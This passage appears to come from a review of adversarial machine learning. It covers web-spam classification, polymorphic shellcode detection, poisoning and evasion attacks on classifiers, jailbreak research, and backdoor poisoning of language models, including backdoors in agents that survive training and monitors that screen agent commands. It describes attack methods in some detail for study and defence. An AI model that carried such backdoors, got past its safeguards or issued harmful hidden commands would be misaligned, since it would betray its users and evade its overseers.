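- The first term covers the l hosts that people have labelled, with y_i equal to +1 for spam and −1 for honest hosts. It penalises scores that are wrong or only barely right.
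- The second keeps the feature weights small to limit overfitting.
- The third keeps the individual adjustments small. Without it, WITCH could match every label by adjusting each host separately and learn nothing general.
- The fourth runs over all links from a host i to a host j, including hosts without labels. The weight a_ij is the logarithm of one plus the number of links between them, so a thousand links don't count a thousand times as much as one.

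The constants λ₁, λ₂ and γ set the balance between the terms. The function Φ represents the observation about honest sites. In its purely one-directional form it is

Φ(s_i, s_j) = max(0, s_j − s_i)²,

which penalises a link only if its target looks more like spam than its source. If a host with a score of −1 links to one with a score of +1, the penalty is 4. A link in the opposite direction costs nothing. As a result, linking to known spam raises a host's score, and receiving links from known honest hosts lowers it.

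To the researchers' surprise, this was not the best choice. Some hosts receive links only from spam and link only to honest hosts. Any score between those of their neighbours carries no penalty, so the links don't help determine where they belong. The final version therefore mixes in 10% of an ordinary two-way penalty, (s_i − s_j)². In the example, the penalty for a link from spam to an honest host is now 0.4, compared with 4 for a link in the other direction. The mixture worked much better, but it again gives spammers a small reward for linking to honest sites, and the researchers did not test whether spammers could exploit this.

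The main benchmark was 11,402 British hosts with 236 features each, from the Web Spam Challenge, a public competition. WITCH was trained on 4,363 labelled hosts and tested on 1,851. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen spam host scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC, a tenth of the training labels | AUC, all training labels |
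|---|---|---|
| Features only | 0.859 | 0.917 |
| Features and link penalty | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| Adjustments and link penalty, no features | 0.919 | 0.954 |
| WITCH (all three) | 0.928 | 0.963 |
| Earlier method using links only | 0.906 | 0.948 |
| Support vector machine refined with neighbours' predictions | 0.919 | 0.953 |
| Winner of the challenge's first track | – | 0.956 |

The link penalty did not improve a classifier that was trained on all the labels and had to derive every score from features. The large improvement came with individual adjustments to each host's score, which let a host's links override what its pages suggested. Abernethy and colleagues thought the features might have been inadequate partly because spammers had designed their pages to look authentic. They also blamed noisy labels, since human judges often disagreed about what counted as spam.

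WITCH beat the challenge winner by a small margin, putting 3.7% of the spam–honest pairs in the wrong order compared with the winner's 4.4%. The researchers properly chose λ₁, λ₂ and γ on held-out training data, but they compared ways of weighting links on the test set. The AUCs from that comparison ranged from 0.952 to 0.965, a wider spread than the gap between WITCH and the winner. The challenge's second track, which the researchers entered, provides better evidence. It used the same collection of hosts but different features and a new split into training and test data, and WITCH achieved a higher AUC than all ten other entries.

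The limit may not last. In slides for a talk on WITCH, Abernethy, Chapelle and Castillo wrote that good hosts "almost NEVER" link to spam, but on a later slide they listed exceptions, including blog spam and link swapping. A spammer can get a good host to link to spam by posting links in a blog's comments or persuading its owner to trade links. The benchmark could not show how often spammers would do this in response to WITCH, because it was a snapshot of sites built before WITCH existed.

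### Malware that changes its appearance

Song and colleagues asked whether an intrusion detection system can learn to recognise malicious code that looks different every time. They studied shellcode, short code that an intruder injects into a vulnerable program to take control of it. Attackers have tools that automatically produce many versions with different bytes but the same effect. A signature, a fixed pattern that a detector searches for, only works against these versions if they have something recognisable in common.

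The researchers took 10,000 samples from each of six such tools to measure how much the samples had in common. They calculated how widely the bytes varied across a tool's samples, and how much pairs of samples still differed after allowing for simple shifts in position, with a deduction for bytes that never changed. They multiplied these two values and divided by the result for random bytes, so a score of 1 means that a tool's code looks as varied as random data.

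The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.96. The weaker tools left obvious traces that a signature could catch, which explains why some existing detectors worked. But the traces differed from tool to tool, so a signature for one would not catch the others, and the strongest tool left almost nothing to find. A looser pattern would also flag harmless traffic. Song and colleagues considered even a 0.1% false positive rate unusable for most purposes, because it would produce hundreds of alerts per second on a fast network.

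They concluded that modelling this kind of code with signatures, or with certain statistical models, is "likely an intractable problem". The word "infeasibility" in their paper's title is a little stronger than the evidence, because they measured how varied the code is but did not prove that no learner could recognise it. They called their measure an approximation at best, and samples with very different bytes may still share structure that it misses.

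"On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode" recommends modelling normal traffic instead of malicious content, so that defenders don't have to keep up with every new disguise. The paper also examines a weakness of this approach, which is that attackers can make malicious traffic resemble normal traffic. To make the approach more practical, it discusses having a detector send unusual traffic to a closely monitored copy of the server, which confirms whether the traffic is an attack. A false alarm then only delays a harmless request.

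The one firm limit on this attacker is that the disguised code still has to run. This restricts the code's behaviour much more than its appearance, so it is of little use to a detector that looks only at bytes.

Other researchers were already building detectors that used emulators, which are software imitations of processors. *Network-Level Polymorphic Shellcode Detection Using Emulation* (Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, 2006) proposed running incoming network data on an emulator. Any malicious code in the data starts to run there, and the detector can recognise its behaviour without harm to a real machine. *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks using Network-level Emulation* (Polychronakis, 2009) describes the approach as concentrating "not on how the code looks, but on what the code does".

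His detector ran on several working networks for more than a year and caught over 1.2 million attacks with no false alarms, which is strong evidence that the method is practical. The attacks used only 41 distinct disguising routines, most of them variations on simple, well-known ones. This suggests that real attackers were less inventive than Song and colleagues feared. But the count includes only attacks the detector caught, so it can't show how many better-disguised ones it missed.

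Emulation avoids the problem that Song and colleagues identified, but it relies on expert-written rules for suspicious behaviour rather than on learning, and those rules can be too narrow. *Comprehensive Shellcode Detection using Runtime Heuristics* (Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, 2010), which appeared a month after the special issue, reported that existing emulation-based detectors recognised only code that unpacks itself as it runs and missed other kinds, even code with no disguise. The researchers added rules for behaviour that those other kinds have in common, and their detector ran for five months on working networks without a false alarm.

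A detector on the network also has to read the traffic in order to run it, and it can't do so if the sender and receiver encrypt their connection. Polychronakis therefore expected that detection might soon have to move to the receiving computers.

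## What became of the editors' three open problems after 2010

### Predicting arms races

Laskov was already working on the first problem, predicting how arms races develop, when the special issue appeared. In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) asked how much effort it takes to poison a detector that keeps learning while in use. They chose a simple detector popular in intrusion detection. It represents each web request as a point, takes the average of its training points as the centre of normal traffic, and raises an alarm when a new request lies more than a fixed radius from that centre.

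To get an exploit past it, an attacker first sends harmless requests that fall just inside the radius, on the side nearest the exploit. The detector accepts them and adds them to the average, so the centre creeps towards the exploit until the exploit counts as normal too. Kloft and Laskov calculated what it takes to move the centre by a distance D, measured in radii, when the detector starts with n training points:

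- If the detector keeps all its data, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, because each new point shifts the average less than the one before.
- If the training set has a fixed size, so that new points displace old ones, about nD points are enough.
- If the training set has a fixed size and the attacker supplies only a share ν of the incoming data, the centre moves by at most ν / (1 − ν) on average, however long the attack lasts.

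The cap exists because normal traffic pulls the centre back. Each attack point pushes the centre outwards by a fixed amount, while each normal point pulls it back in proportion to the distance D it has moved. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, where ν is the attacker's share of the traffic, so the attacker needs a share of at least D / (1 + D) to move the centre that far. This has the same form as Kearns and Li's bound, with distance in place of the error rate.

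The formula was quite accurate on real traffic from a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST. For one exploit it gave a critical share of 15.2%, and in simulation the attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. Across 20 kinds of exploit, the attacker needed to control about 5% to 15% of the traffic, which is a lot on a busy site but perhaps not on a quiet one.

Keeping all the data would have helped much less than the exponential formula suggests, because the exploits lay less than 0.18 radii outside the boundary, too close for exponential growth to make much difference. With 1,000 training points, the hardest exploit would take at least 196 attack points if the detector kept all the data and 179 if it didn't. The main protection is the cap on the attacker's share, provided that normal traffic doesn't drift. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) added bounds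 for a defender who also limits the false positive rate.

The best attack on this detector is easy to write down because the detector is only an average. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to compute a damaging training point for a much more capable classifier:

1. Copy an example from one class and give it the label of the other.
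2. Train the classifier with this point included, and measure its loss on a separate set of examples.
3. Calculate how a tiny shift in the point would change the trained classifier, and therefore the loss. A support vector machine's solution changes smoothly with its training data, so the attacker can do this without retraining for every possible shift.
4. Move the point a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and repeat until the gains run out.

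They tried this on classifiers trained on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart. In the runs they showed, adding a single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Results varied a lot with such small training sets. Unlike the SpamBayes attackers, the attacker here chose the added image's label and knew all the training data.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a group that again included Laskov, used the same idea for evasion. Their classifiers compute a score g(x) that is positive for malicious files. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves

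minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much the file has changed. The attacker follows the slope of g downhill, and stops at the permitted distance.

The main test used classifiers that sorted PDF files by their counts of structural keywords. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. This is the kind of limit the editors had in mind, but it gave little protection. Adding five to ten keywords almost always evaded a linear support vector machine with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Attackers who could not see the trained classifier did nearly as well by training a copy on 100 files labeled with the original's outputs.

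Neural networks seemed much more robust at first, but only because the initial attack was weak. Their scores were almost flat for most malicious files, so the attacker had no slope to follow. When the researchers added a term that drew each file towards typical legitimate ones, many more attacks succeeded.

Laskov had drawn a similar conclusion too early. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Biggio and Roli recall that he and Nedim Šrndić tested a nonlinear PDF detector and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. Laskov and Šrndić suspected that the nonlinearity itself made the detector robust. But their attack suited linear classifiers, and when they later used the slope-following method, nonlinear detectors proved vulnerable too.

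Computer vision researchers found the same weakness while trying to understand what deep networks, neural networks with many layers, learn about images. Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected to see an altered background or a reshaped object. Their 2014 paper attracted so much attention that many later authors dated the start of the field to it. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception, and cite the 2007 workshop and the special issue as evidence that the field was already well established. The dates support them, although they had a stake in the matter because Biggio had helped develop the earlier attacks.

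These methods find an effective attack on a fixed classifier, given a stated limit on the attacker, but they don't predict how attacker and defender will adapt to each other over several rounds. Game theorists have since derived conditions under which a stable pair of strategies exists and is unique, but only if each player knows everything about the other. Biggio and Roli doubt that real attackers pursue the goals assumed in these games. They advise designers to simulate attacks on their own systems before deployment, which at least lets them prepare for the attacker's next move.

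### Lasting defences

The most widely used defence makes such simulation part of the training. In adversarial training, the defender looks for the permitted change to each training example that raises the classifier's loss the most, and trains on the changed example:

minimise over θ the average of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(f(x + δ; θ), y).

Here θ stands for the classifier's adjustable numbers, δ for the attacker's change and ε for the largest change allowed. Dekel and colleagues had similarly prepared for the worst permitted deletion. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) contrasts empirical defences like this one, which researchers can judge only by attacking them, with certified defences, which guarantee that no change smaller than ε will alter the classifier's answer for a given input.

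Neither kind of defence has solved the problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle of more than a decade in which researchers published defences and others broke them with attacks adapted to each one. Adversarial training has withstood such attacks, but it is impractical for large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and doesn't protect against kinds of change that were not used in training. Certified defences need a lot of computation, and their guarantees typically cover only changes so small that some larger ones would also go unnoticed by people.

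Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are even more pessimistic. They first called their position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, but had renamed it *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* by the time it was published at a conference in 2026. (LLMs are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to generate more text.) They start with the small-change problem in image recognition, which is well defined but remains largely unsolved after ten years. The attacker wants a wrong label and may alter each pixel only slightly. Real attackers don't have to keep to that limit, but it let researchers compare defences and sometimes prove that one worked.

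Nobody has found a comparable rule for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content its safeguards should block. Any text might work, and an attacker who has a copy of the model can also retrain it. Success is also harder to measure because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use a second language model as the judge, and attackers may be able to fool it too. Companies change commercial models without announcing it, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

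Lippmann and Laskov thought the problems were tractable because attackers face limits, whereas Rando and colleagues attribute much of the present difficulty to the lack of any limit on attackers that can be specified.

They also answer several more hopeful views. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs and never has to judge when they would be correct. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions. Another is that layers of filters around a model may reduce failures enough in practice. They accept that this protects users, but warn that outsiders have difficulty testing systems that are complicated and kept secret. They also accept that newer models resist average attacks better, but see little improvement in the worst case.

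*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives that progress more weight. It says developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break their safeguards, but acknowledges that attackers can still consistently get around them. The extra effort deters a spammer with a limited budget, but it is a much weaker defence against somebody who needs to succeed only once and can keep trying.

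### Training data at internet scale

The third problem was to build algorithms that could handle internet-sized data. Engineers have in one sense solved it, since they now routinely train language models on hundreds of billions of words or more. But much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can post, and this has changed what an attacker must do to poison the training data.

Researchers used to describe a poisoner's power as a share of the training data, as Kearns and Li had done. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share is the right measure. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, and for the two smallest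 sizes they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The poison was meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Each poisoned document opened with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

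A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 made the attack work at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The attack did not weaken even though the 250 documents' share of the training tokens fell by a factor of more than 20, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

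A threat model that fixes the attacker's share of the training data at, say, 0.1% is therefore misleading for large models. As models grow, the attacker still needs only 250 documents and has a bigger training set to hide them in. With a fixed share of 0.1%, the attack would seem to get harder, because the attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment for the 13-billion-parameter model, against about 7,000 for the smallest. Souly and colleagues consider percentages like 0.1% unrealistic at this scale, although they also cite an estimate that someone could tamper with enough of Wikipedia to reach 0.27% of a typical training set. Even if that is possible, far more people could plant a few hundred pages.

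This is consistent with the earlier bounds. Kearns and Li studied a learner's overall error rate, which a backdoor hardly affects. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, normal traffic keeps pulling the centre back, so the outcome depends on the balance between good and bad data. A trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean text, so clean text does little to correct what the model learns about it. Rare words made SpamBayes vulnerable for a similar reason.

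*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical mechanism, using a model with a single artificial neuron. As the poisoned share π shrinks, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack grows as π^(−1/2) if the neuron can't adapt which features it responds to, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can. With adaptation, cutting the share by a factor of 10,000 requires a trigger 10 times as strong, rather than 100 times. This explains why dilution is a poor defence. It doesn't explain why the number of documents needed should be nearly constant, because the share still matters in this simplified setting.

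Other work from 2026 supports measuring poisoning by the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion, but it doesn't support a universal threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. No backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The proportion did affect concealment, because the backdoor behavior tended to appear without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that results varied widely across models and attack goals. One 8-billion-parameter model mostly resisted a backdoor meant to cause misclassification but was the most susceptible of all the models to one that disabled refusals.

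Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the first stage of training, then put small models through the remaining stages to make them agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoors survived and were stronger in larger models, but they were much weaker when the researchers used very little poison. Every model saw the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training text.

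Defenders have few good options at this scale. Barreno and colleagues' method of testing each new email by retraining the filter is infeasible when a single training run can cost millions of dollars. Screening documents before training does make the attack harder. If a filter removes 90% of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 2,500 to get 250 through. But that may still be feasible, and poison written as ordinary prose is hard to recognise.

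Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do. However well the attacker disguises the poison, the agent eventually has to issue a harmful command, which a monitor can stop before it runs. Polychronakis's shellcode detectors relied on the same constraint on the attacker. The approach would be harder to apply to a poisoned coding agent that inserts a subtle flaw into otherwise working software. Hu and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.
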